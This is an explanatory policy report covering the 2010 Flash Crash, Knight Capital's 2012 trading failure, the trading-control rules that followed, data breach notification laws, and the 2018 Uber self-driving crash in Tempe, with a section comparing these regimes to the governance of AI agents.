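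Traders normally buy an asset where it is cheap and sell its equivalent where it is expensive, which links markets by bringing buyers from one to another. In *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen present suggestive evidence that this activity broke down, leaving a large seller to depend on the buyers in one market.

In 2015 prosecutors and regulators named another suspect in the crash, Navinder Sarao, who traded from London. The CFTC (2015) accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead other traders while intending to cancel them. His software kept four to six very large sell orders close enough to the current price for others to see, but far enough away that they were unlikely to trade. According to the complaint, it ran for more than two hours before the crash and put close to $200 million of selling pressure on the E-mini. Sarao later admitted manipulating the price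 on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010 (CFTC, 2016).

Sarao's admission doesn't settle what caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues examined the orders waiting to trade as well as the completed trades, and found little or no relationship between order imbalances at prices far from the market price and later price changes. They considered it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash, and their simulation supported the staff's explanation of a large, badly executed sale in an already unsettled market. IHS Markit's *A looter, yes. But the cause of the Flash Crash...Noooo* compared him to a looter in a blackout, who exploits it but didn't cause it. The complaint says Sarao used his software on over 400 trading days, and the Flash Crash happened on only one of them.

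The staff's account is probably the best of these, but nobody can rerun the afternoon without Waddell & Reed or without Sarao to test it. Aldrich and colleagues had no access to the trading algorithms, so they couldn't rule out that some reacted to Sarao's orders. They also found that published trade reports for a large share fund were increasingly delayed as the crash began. These delays may have frightened traders away or may just have been a symptom of heavy trading.

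### Knight Capital

The cause of the failure at Knight is much more certain, because the fault was inside one firm. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the failure from the firm's own systems.

Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. If a customer wanted 500 shares, the router might send five orders for 100 shares each, and a counter stopped it when it had bought 500. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending orders after the customer's order had been filled.

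In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician installed it on only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require anyone else to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled their orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg and kept trading without counting the shares it had already traded.

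Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the router. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or sound an alarm, and it lagged during heavy trading. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers tried to fix the router while it was trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then started running Power Peg too.

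Knight checked incoming orders, but the 212 orders were valid and the fault arose after the last check. A program that compared the shares leaving the router with the shares customers had ordered could have caught the fault without anyone needing to understand the code.

Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not consider whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

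### A rule older than both failures

Knight's conduct already violated the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. The rule covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. Some brokers had let customers send orders under the broker's identifier with no checks, a practice known as naked access.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a hypothetical faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff took two minutes to notice, it would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

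The rule requires automatic checks before an order reaches the market. These checks must be reasonably designed to block orders that exceed the broker's preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look mistaken because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must control the checks itself, with narrow exceptions for customers that are also registered brokers. It must also keep a written description of the checks and review their effectiveness at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. Brokers still have these duties, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* (2025).

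The SEC published the proposal for this rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), on 26 January, more than three months before the Flash Crash. It adopted the text with only narrow changes six months after the crash, so the crash did not supply the rule's content. The final document cites the crash as a "striking example" of how fast markets can move, and the crash may have made objections harder to sustain. But the rule applies to securities, whereas the crash began in futures. Waddell & Reed's sale was also deliberate, so a check for mistaken orders might well have let it through.

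The rule already existed when Knight's failure occurred, and Knight became the first firm the SEC punished for breaking it (SEC, 2013). Knight had to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

The rule has all five parts of a distinct governance category, but it is closer to an extension of broker supervision, because the people who examine brokers' controls already examined brokers. The rule also shows that a certificate can mean little. Knight's chief executive signed one in March 2012, after eight senior employees had signed supporting statements, but because of a drafting error it certified only that Knight had "processes" for complying. Better wording would not have prevented the loss, since none of the reviews behind the certificate had covered the risk of a router malfunction.

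### Trading halts, order records and exchange systems

The other main rules came later, and their links to the two failures vary.

| Rule | Proposed | Outcome | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access rule | January 2010 | Adopted November 2010 | Brokers |
| Single-stock trading halts | May 2010 | Approved June 2010 | Stock exchanges |
| Consolidated audit trail | May 2010 | Adopted July 2012 | Exchanges and brokers |
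| EU rules on algorithmic trading | October 2011 | In force January 2018 | Trading firms and exchanges |
| Regulation SCI | March 2013 | Adopted November 2014 | Exchanges and other market operators |
| Regulation AT | December 2015 | Withdrawn June 2020 | Futures traders, brokers and exchanges |
| Electronic trading risk principles | June 2020 | Adopted December 2020 | Futures exchanges |

The trading halts, or circuit breakers, have the clearest link to the Flash Crash. American exchanges had used market-wide breakers since the crash of 1987, but the Dow Jones index had to fall 10 per cent to trigger one, and on 6 May 2010 it fell slightly less than that. The U.S. Senate's *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010) records senators asking about policy changes within the month. By June the exchanges had a trial rule that stopped trading for five minutes in any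 S&P 500 share that moved 10 per cent within five minutes. In 2013 they began a pilot scheme that blocks trades too far from a share's recent average price, and the SEC made it permanent in 2019. The first market-wide halt now comes at a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500.

These changes closely match what went wrong, which is good evidence that the crash caused them. The five-second pause in Chicago also suggested that a halt could work. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure, because the delayed trade reports began to carry a "late" label shortly after the pause, which may have helped restore confidence.

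The consolidated audit trail is a single database of orders in American shares and options. Exchanges and brokers must report each order when it arrives and whenever someone changes, forwards, cancels or completes it, so that investigators can follow it from the customer to the trade. The agencies' staffs had needed nearly five months to reconstruct the afternoon of the crash from separate records. The SEC proposed the database less than three weeks after the crash, so it was probably already working on the idea. Brokers started reporting to it only in 2020. In 2025 the SEC allowed them to leave out individual customers' names, addresses and birth years, because a database that can identify every investor is a tempting target for thieves.

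Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) covers the computers of exchanges, clearing houses and large private trading venues. Operators must test their systems and backups, tell the SEC promptly about significant failures, and review their systems every year. Much of this had been voluntary since about 1990. Officials cited Knight when they proposed making these practices compulsory, but the regulation doesn't apply to brokers like Knight. The SEC proposed adding the largest brokers in 2023 and dropped the plan in 2025.

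### The European rules

The EU's 2014 markets directive, MiFID II, explicitly regulates algorithmic trading, which it defines as trading in which a computer decides details such as an order's timing, price or quantity with limited or no human involvement. The definition excludes programs that only choose which exchange to send an order to. The EU was due to revise its earlier directive anyway, so the Flash Crash may have influenced MiFID II's content more than its timing.

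Firms must tell regulators that they use automated trading. They must test an algorithm outside the live market before using it, then release it with preset limits, such as how many securities it can trade and how large a position it can build. They also need a shut-off function that can immediately cancel all their outstanding orders at every exchange. Staff must monitor trading in real time, and automatic alerts must arrive within five seconds of a problem.

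Orders carry labels showing which algorithm produced them and who was responsible, so an exchange can trace a large number of strange orders to their source. Every year the firm must assess its own compliance in a report that its risk staff write and its senior managers approve. Its internal auditors, if it has any, must examine the report.

Many of these requirements seem to cover controls that Knight lacked. A working shut-off function would have helped only if someone had been willing to use it, but automatic limits on a new release might have stopped the router within seconds. The annual self-assessment is a weaker protection, because Knight's own reviews had found its controls satisfactory.

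### The rule the CFTC abandoned

In December 2015 the CFTC unanimously proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. It would have required risk controls at trading firms, at the brokers that handle their trades and at futures exchanges. Firms that used algorithms and connected directly to an exchange would have had to register with the CFTC, even if they traded only their own money.

They and other registered firms would also have had to keep their algorithms' source code and let CFTC staff inspect it without a subpoena, according to Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*. They would have had to record who made each significant change to the code, when and why, according to Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles*.

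Traders guard their source code because a competitor who saw it could copy or exploit their strategy. The CFTC softened its proposed Regulation Automated Trading in 2016, reducing three levels of controls to two, but most of the industry still opposed it. In June 2020 the commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw it. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) contains their reasons.

The chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that Regulation AT wrongly treated automated trading as riskier than other electronic trading, where a person can also type in a disastrous order. He said it would have locked in a list of controls drawn up in 2015, although futures volumes had since grown by over 50 per cent. He thought exchanges understood the risks better than the regulator did and needed room to adapt. Brian Quintenz, who voted with him, called the demand for source code "likely unconstitutional"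 and thought self-interest already led firms and exchanges to adopt good controls.

The CFTC proposed three principles in place of Regulation AT. Exchanges must have rules for traders that prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading. They must also check every electronic order before it trades and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The CFTC judges whether an exchange's rules and checks are reasonably designed for the purpose.

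Rostin Behnam voted against both the withdrawal and the new proposal. He pointed out that Regulation AT had more than six pages of rules, while the principles were "all of three sentences long". The principles did not define "market disruption", and the CFTC itself said they might not require exchanges to do anything new. Behnam also worried that the vague wording would let a future commission punish an exchange for breaking a requirement nobody had known about. Dan Berkovitz supported consulting on the principles but opposed the withdrawal. He accepted that parts of Regulation AT had gone too far but thought its approach to the sources of risk was worth keeping.

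The CFTC approved the final principles by a 4–1 vote in December 2020, with Behnam dissenting (Rosen, 2020). Its *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) places the new duties on exchanges, so a firm that trades its own money through an algorithm is subject mainly to the exchange's rules.

In the autumn of 2019, runaway algorithms increased the data traffic in one interest-rate future tenfold. The exchange raised its penalties and began cutting off repeat offenders. Tarbert's side saw this as an exchange adapting quickly. Behnam replied that mandatory limits on messages could have prevented the episode.

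Tarbert had a good case against a fixed list, but the market access rule shows that a regulator can require specific controls without fixing their settings. Under that rule, brokers must have a capital limit but can choose the figure. Quintenz's argument from self-interest is harder to accept after Knight, which lost almost 40 times as much as it later paid in penalties. Knight had a strong financial reason to prevent the accident, and it still happened.

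The source code requirement might have achieved less than either side expected. Knight's new code worked on every server that had it, but an old program was still running on the eighth server. An inspector who read the new code would have missed this problem. A log of which software Knight had installed on each server would have been more useful and much less sensitive.

### How far these rules fit AI agents

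All these rules rely on knowing whose software is trading. An order reaches a stock exchange under a broker's identifier, and the broker is legally responsible for it even if a customer's algorithm sent it. The same is true in practice of an AI agent that works inside one company's systems, since the company gave it access. It is harder to tell whose agent is acting when it logs in to an outside website with a customer's password, because the login may identify only the customer. Labels like those on European orders would help, though an operator with something to hide could leave them off.

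Markets also limit what trading software can do. An order has a price and a quantity, so a simple program can compare it with a limit before the order leaves the firm. The same kind of check works for an agent that spends money. Deleting a file or sending an email has no comparable unit of size, and the harm depends on which file or email. An operator can still require a person's approval for particular actions, but somebody has to think of those actions beforehand.

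An exchange can stop all trading in a share and cancel trades afterwards, but nobody can stop and reverse activity across all the websites, databases and inboxes an AI agent might reach.

AI agents also differ from automated trading in how their records are kept. Exchanges timestamp every order, and an agent's operator could similarly log every action the agent takes through its tools. But if the agent works across several companies' systems, each company may hold only part of the record, and no consolidated audit trail joins the parts. Even complete records can fail to explain why a system acted as it did. Aldrich and colleagues had millisecond data on the Flash Crash and still couldn't tell why particular algorithms had stopped buying.

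Testing is also less reliable for AI agents, which may respond differently to the same request on another day. Ordinary software usually does the same thing when given the same input, so retesting Power Peg in 2005 would have shown Knight that the counter was missing. Checks just before an action are therefore more valuable for agents, because they work whatever caused the mistake. Knight could have done this by counting shares, but an agent's operator would have to decide whether deleting a database was part of what the customer asked for, which a program can't determine by counting.

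## Data breaches and the duty to notify

Other traders could see Knight Capital's mistake within minutes because it moved prices. Data theft is much harder to notice because copying a database leaves the original in place. The company may see nothing wrong, and the people listed in the database have no way to check. Breach notification laws require an organisation that loses control of personal information to tell the people concerned. California passed the first such law in the United States in 2002, and every state had one by 2018.

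### The California payroll breach

In April 2002 an intruder broke into the Teale Data Center, which ran computers for many California state departments. Its payroll records held the Social Security numbers of 265,000 state employees, including the governor, Gray Davis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyber Crime Fighters Escape Funding Cut*. American lenders use these numbers to identify people, so a thief who has one can often borrow money in its owner's name. The state took a month to notice the intrusion and another two weeks to tell its employees, according to Washington Technology's *Infotech and the Law* (2003).

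Davis signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) that September, and it took effect in July 2003. Senator Steve Peace had introduced the bill on 12 February, before the breach, but legislators amended it repeatedly, so the original text may not have included the duty to notify. The duty was in the bill by June, when the Investment Company Institute, a trade body for investment funds, opposed it in a letter, *California Senate Bill 1386, June 2002* (2002). The Institute called the bill overbroad and vague and predicted that it would not reduce identity theft.

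Joe Simitian, a member of the State Assembly who worked on the law, later attributed its passage partly to "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures". He also cited a news story on page three and the personal experiences of the state's 120 legislators. The breach probably helped, since employees had just waited six weeks for a warning and the bill addressed that problem. But Simitian's account suggests that the law might not have passed if circumstances had been slightly different.

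### ChoicePoint and the other states

For the next 19 months no other state had such a law in force. ChoicePoint was a data broker that sold personal files to businesses such as insurers and employers. In February 2005 it wrote to about 35,000 Californians to warn them that criminals posing as small businesses had opened accounts and bought files. Officials in other states demanded that the company warn their residents too, and the number of people affected eventually reached 163,000.

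Breach notification laws took effect in eight states in 2005 and in 19 more in 2006 (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, 2011). By the end of 2009, 45 states had such a law. South Dakota and Alabama passed the last two state laws in March 2018. Congress held at least four hearings on the subject in 2005 but passed no general notification law in response.

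The timing suggests that ChoicePoint mattered a great deal, though later breaches kept pressure on legislators. Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that the states worst affected by identity theft acted first, as they should have if the amount of theft had been driving legislators. States seem more likely to have reacted to national news and then copied one another.

ChoicePoint's breach became a national scandal because California's notification law, the first of its kind, led the company to send letters to the people affected. That law therefore helped cause the scandal that spread notification laws to other states.

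### What California's law requires

The law covers any business that operates in California and owns or licenses computerised personal information. Personal information means a name together with something sensitive, such as a Social Security number, driving licence number or medical details. An online username with its password also counts. A breach occurs when someone acquires data without authorisation in a way that compromises its security, confidentiality or integrity.

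The business must notify each Californian whose unencrypted information an unauthorised person has acquired or has probably acquired. Encrypted information is exempt unless the intruder probably also took a key that could make it readable. A company that stores the data for someone else must tell the owner immediately, and the owner then tells the individuals.

Until 2026, California law set no fixed deadline for notifying customers of a data breach and required only that businesses avoid unreasonable delay. Businesses now have 30 calendar days from learning of the breach, according to Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines imposes 30 day notice requirement* (2025). They can take longer if the police need them to, or if they are still determining the extent of the breach or repairing the system. If more than 500 Californians are affected, the business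 must also send the state's Attorney General a sample of the letter. The California Legislature's *SB 446* now requires this within 15 days of notifying customers.

The law lets customers sue for any damage a violation causes them, and the Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition law. Other states set fixed limits on civil penalties, which in 2009 were $10,000 in Arizona and $500,000 in Florida.

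### A stolen customer list

Suppose an Oregon company rents out camper vans and keeps its booking records with a hosting firm. On 2 March the hosting firm discovers that an intruder has copied the records, and it tells the rental company the next day. The rental company then has until 2 April to notify its Californian customers.

The records include 12,000 Californians. For 7,000 of them, the intruder has names and driving licence numbers in plain text, so the company must write to them. Another 4,000 booked after the company began encrypting licence numbers, and it doesn't have to write to them as long as the encryption key is safe. The remaining 1,000 only asked for a quote, so the file has just their names and travel dates. The law doesn't require a letter to them either, even though the travel dates could help a burglar.

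The company posts 7,000 letters on 1 April, so its sample letter must reach the Attorney General by 16 April. If an investigator discovers on 20 April that the intruder also took the encryption key, the company has to write to the other 4,000 customers. Customers elsewhere are covered by their own states' laws, some of which require a letter only if the breach is likely to cause harm.

If the company instead stays silent until August, a customer who lost money in May could sue, but would have to show that an earlier warning would have helped. A separate California privacy law may cost the company more. When poor security leads to the theft of unencrypted data, it lets customers of larger businesses claim $107 to $799 each without proving any loss. For 7,000 people, that comes to between about $750,000 and $5.6 million. Notifying customers promptly doesn't remove this liability, and it would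 alert all 7,000 that they could claim.

California's notification law defines a breach, specifies who must give notice and sets a consequence, but it falls short of a distinct governance category. A business doesn't have to keep a record of breaches it decides not to report. The Attorney General has received sample notification letters since 2012, but the law doesn't require anyone to examine whether a business was right not to report a breach.

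### Telling regulators and investors

European data protection law fills both gaps. Since May 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organisations to report a breach to a national data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. They must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. They have to document every breach, reported or not, so that the authority can check their decisions. Organisations that break these rules can be fined up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

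The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours, limiting reports to higher-risk breaches and introducing a common form, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). In August, the proposal was still in committee in the Parliament, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026). The 72-hour rule applies until a new law replaces it.

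In July 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule requiring listed companies to publicly disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The Attorney General can delay disclosure if it would endanger national security or public safety. The rule also covers incidents in which no personal data is stolen, such as an attack that stops a factory.

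Banking associations have asked the SEC to withdraw the requirement, arguing that publicity can help attackers while a company is still dealing with an intrusion. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) collects the responses to their request. RANE, a risk intelligence firm, warns that weaker rules might lead some companies to spend less on security.

| Rule | Who is told | Deadline | What starts the clock |
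|---|---|---|---|
| California | Affected residents | 30 days | Discovering or learning of the breach |
| GDPR | Data protection authority | 72 hours | Becoming aware of the breach |
| SEC | Investors | 4 business days | Deciding that the incident is material |
| US critical infrastructure law (not yet in effect) | Federal cybersecurity agency | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment | Reasonably believing an incident occurred, or paying |

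### SolarWinds, Colonial Pipeline and a rule that is still pending

In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds software, which many companies and federal agencies used to manage their networks. The government learned how far the intrusion had spread only after FireEye, a security company, chose to disclose its own breach that December. In May 2021 criminals locked computers at Colonial Pipeline and demanded a ransom. The company shut down the largest fuel pipeline on the American east coast for several days and paid about $4.4 million.

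Within about three weeks, the Transportation Security Administration used its existing powers to order major pipeline operators to report cyber incidents. Congress followed in March 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which covers sectors such as energy, water and health care. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the law to both attacks and adds that fear of Russian cyberattacks after the invasion of Ukraine made it more urgent. The law closely fits the SolarWinds case, in which the government had depended on a victim's goodwill to learn of a national problem.

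The Act sets the two deadlines but leaves the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to decide exactly which organisations and incidents it covers. CISA published a draft rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for a final one. It held further public meetings in June 2026, and *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) examines them for signs of what might change. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

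Many comments on the draft CIRCIA rule asked for a narrower scope and less overlap with other rules. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* points out that one incident at a power or water company can already require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross replied that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule around existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

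### Did the state laws reduce identity theft?

To test whether notification laws reduce identity theft, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti used complaints that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission in all 50 states, for each half-year from 2002 to 2009. Counts of reported breaches can't answer this question, because companies start reporting breaches when a law requires it, so the totals rise even if security is improving.

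States passed their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in complaints when a state's law took effect with the change over the same period in states where the law did not change. They also allowed for income, unemployment, population, other types of fraud and laws that let people freeze their credit reports. The published paper estimates that notification laws reduced identity theft by 6.1 per cent on average. An earlier version with the same design estimated 5.7 per cent, with an error range of about 2 to 10 per cent.

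Both versions describe this as a fall in identity theft caused by breaches, but the earlier version's calculations use all reported identity theft. In one survey the researchers cite, about 35 per cent of identity fraud came from information that businesses controlled. If the laws affected only those cases, a 5.7 per cent fall in the total would mean that identity theft from business data fell by about 16 per cent, a respectable result for a law that only requires notification.

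There are good reasons to be cautious about the 5.7 per cent figure. The team's first analysis found no effect, and Romanosky said in 2008 that there didn't "seem to be any evidence" of one, according to a news report reproduced on the BreachExchange mailing list. A later analysis of data up to 2007 found a reduction of about 2 per cent, according to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. In the analysis that produced the 5.7 per cent figure, the effect was weaker when the researchers measured complaints per head, and stricter laws did no better than lenient ones. The method also compares states that adopted laws later with states that already had them, which can distort the result if a law's effect changes over time.

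Complaints are an imperfect measure too, since a notification law may prompt more victims to file them. The study used newspaper coverage of identity theft to allow for this, and the result held. On balance, the laws probably had a small effect, but the evidence is too unstable to determine its size.

Newer research has not changed this conclusion much. Bisogni and Asghari's *More Than a Suspect* (2020) studied a longer period and also found a slight reduction. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the effectiveness of disclosure laws "far from settled". It examines whether companies act to protect their reputation and sales, which is the main way these laws are supposed to improve security.

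### Too many letters, too much discretion and too little reward for candour

Fred Cate, a law professor, argued that people who receive too many breach notices stop paying attention to them. He also thought notices were the wrong remedy, because a letter just passes the burden to the victim if breaches cause real harm and wastes money if they don't.

Consumers' behaviour partly supports him. Fewer than 10 per cent of the people affected by the ChoicePoint breach took up free credit monitoring, and in another study 44 per cent of identity theft victims ignored their notification letters. In a survey that Senator Simitian later cited, 28 per cent of recipients didn't understand the possible consequences after reading the letter. California now requires the letters to use headings such as "What Happened" and "What You Can Do".

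Notification letters can be useful even if nobody reads them, because sending them costs the company money and embarrasses it, which gives it a reason to protect data better. The financial pressure may be modest, though. One study that Romanosky and colleagues cite found that share prices fell by 0.6 per cent on the day of disclosure and soon recovered. The retailer TJX reported costs of $178 million from a breach of over 47 million customer records, yet its quarterly profits were 47 per cent higher a year later.

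Requiring notice only when harm is likely would reduce the number of letters, but it leaves that judgement to the company, which has an interest in not sending them. In 2016, for example, hackers stole data on 57 million Uber passengers and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through a programme meant to reward researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. It told the public a year later. In 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime.

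Prosecutions like that are rare and depend on someone finding out. The European requirement to document unreported breaches seems a better safeguard, because a regulator can ask for the file without knowing that something is wrong. But the company still has to notice the breach. All these deadlines start when an organisation learns or decides something, so a company that doesn't monitor its systems may never have to report anything. A duty to notify needs to come with a duty to monitor, because otherwise it favours careless companies.

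Companies that look for breaches and disclose them may face lawsuits, as the camper van company would. CIRCIA tries to reduce this disincentive by barring regulators from basing an enforcement action solely on an organisation's report, and by barring lawsuits over the act of reporting. If an organisation doesn't report, CISA can demand information and then issue a subpoena. As with aircraft accidents, the law separates reporting from blame. That works for reports to a government agency, but it can't work for letters to customers, which are partly meant to tell people that they may have a claim.

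### Why notification often comes first

A legislature can require notification of a failure without agreeing on how to prevent it. Congress needed a reliable pressure test before boiler inspections could do much good, and the CFTC's plan for trading algorithms failed partly over which controls to require. In 2002 legislators would have struggled to list what makes a database secure, and the list would soon have been out of date. To require notification, they only had to agree that people should know when someone had taken their data. The exemption for encrypted data rewarded encryption without requiring it.

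The cost to the state is also low because companies pay for the letters. The official record of SB 446 shows that it needed no appropriation or fiscal committee review. The California Legislature's *AB825*, a 2021 bill that included the parallel rules for public agencies, did need fiscal review, presumably because public bodies would have to pay.

Opponents of a breach notification law can complain about its cost and vagueness, but they would find it awkward to argue in public that customers are better off not knowing about a breach. Simitian, then new to the Assembly, admitted that he had wanted a bill that was likely to pass. The same political advantages help explain why legislators have turned to reporting duties for AI incidents.

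Notification isn't always the first duty lawmakers impose after a failure. The steamboat Act of 1838, for example, began with inspections. Notification laws are also easier to pass than to put into effect. Congress agreed on CIRCIA's deadlines in 2022, and officials have since spent more than four years working out who must meet them.

A notification law can make stricter laws easier to pass later, because it produces a public record of failures. In 2002, California passed a law requiring businesses to report breaches. It passed another in 2004 requiring them to take reasonable security measures, and in 2018 it added fixed damages for victims of poor security.

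## Self-driving car crashes and responsibility when software drives

Car crashes are hard to miss, unlike losses of customer data, which a company may not notice. When a self-driving car crashes, it is difficult to decide who is responsible because traffic law assumes that a person is driving.

Engineers grade vehicle automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 2 car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. From Level 3 upwards, the software does all the driving in at least some conditions, and American regulators call it an automated driving system. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the software signals. A Level 4 car doesn't need anyone on standby as long as it stays within the conditions it was designed for.

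### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's records.

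| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, though partly in the car's lane |
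| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to react. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it ignored her earlier positions, so it treated her as a series of new objects that had not yet moved, even though she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it would not have expected her to cross away from a crosswalk. Uber trained its safety drivers to expect such crossings, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

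The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from making the car brake violently. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would avoid the crash altogether. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

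Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. When Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, ran a track test in which the same model either avoided a dummy or slowed down considerably.

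### The safety driver and the company

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. She looked down about six seconds before the car hit Herzberg, looked up with one second left, and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

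The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and called it a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. She had completed the test route 73 times. As the software improves, the person monitoring it has less to do and is more likely to miss the occasional failure.

Uber had made this problem worse. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras pointing at its safety drivers but rarely checked the recordings. The checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones, which should have prompted more systematic checks. The division that ran the tests had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager.

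IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Arizona had collected no safety information from the companies testing self-driving cars there. Before the fatal crash, Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 crashes and incidents, most of them minor, while driving themselves.

The local prosecutor's office had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it passed the case to another county. In March 2019 that county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but did not explain why, according to Jones Day (2019). Meyer (2019) reported that Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

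Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone in her position could reasonably have responded instantly.

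According to the NTSB's figures, the safety driver didn't need to react instantly, but she did need to be watching the road. A better defence is that Uber gave one person a job that people do badly and didn't check whether she was doing it. That doesn't excuse her watching a television show, but it makes it hard to accept that only she was criminally charged.

### The crash-reporting order of 2021

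The NTSB can only recommend changes. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicles, to require a safety assessment from anyone testing automated driving on public roads, and to evaluate each one. At the time, these assessments were voluntary, and NHTSA did not approve or reject them.

In June 2021, NHTSA ordered 108 companies to report crashes, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. NHTSA said it had been getting crash notifications late and unevenly. The Tempe crash is at best a small part of the explanation, because the order came more than three years later and also covers Level 2 systems, which millions of ordinary cars have.

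NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, requires crash reports only from the manufacturers and operators that NHTSA names, not from private owners. A crash on a public road counts if the driving automation system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company isn't exempt from reporting just because the software handed back control at the last moment.

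| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
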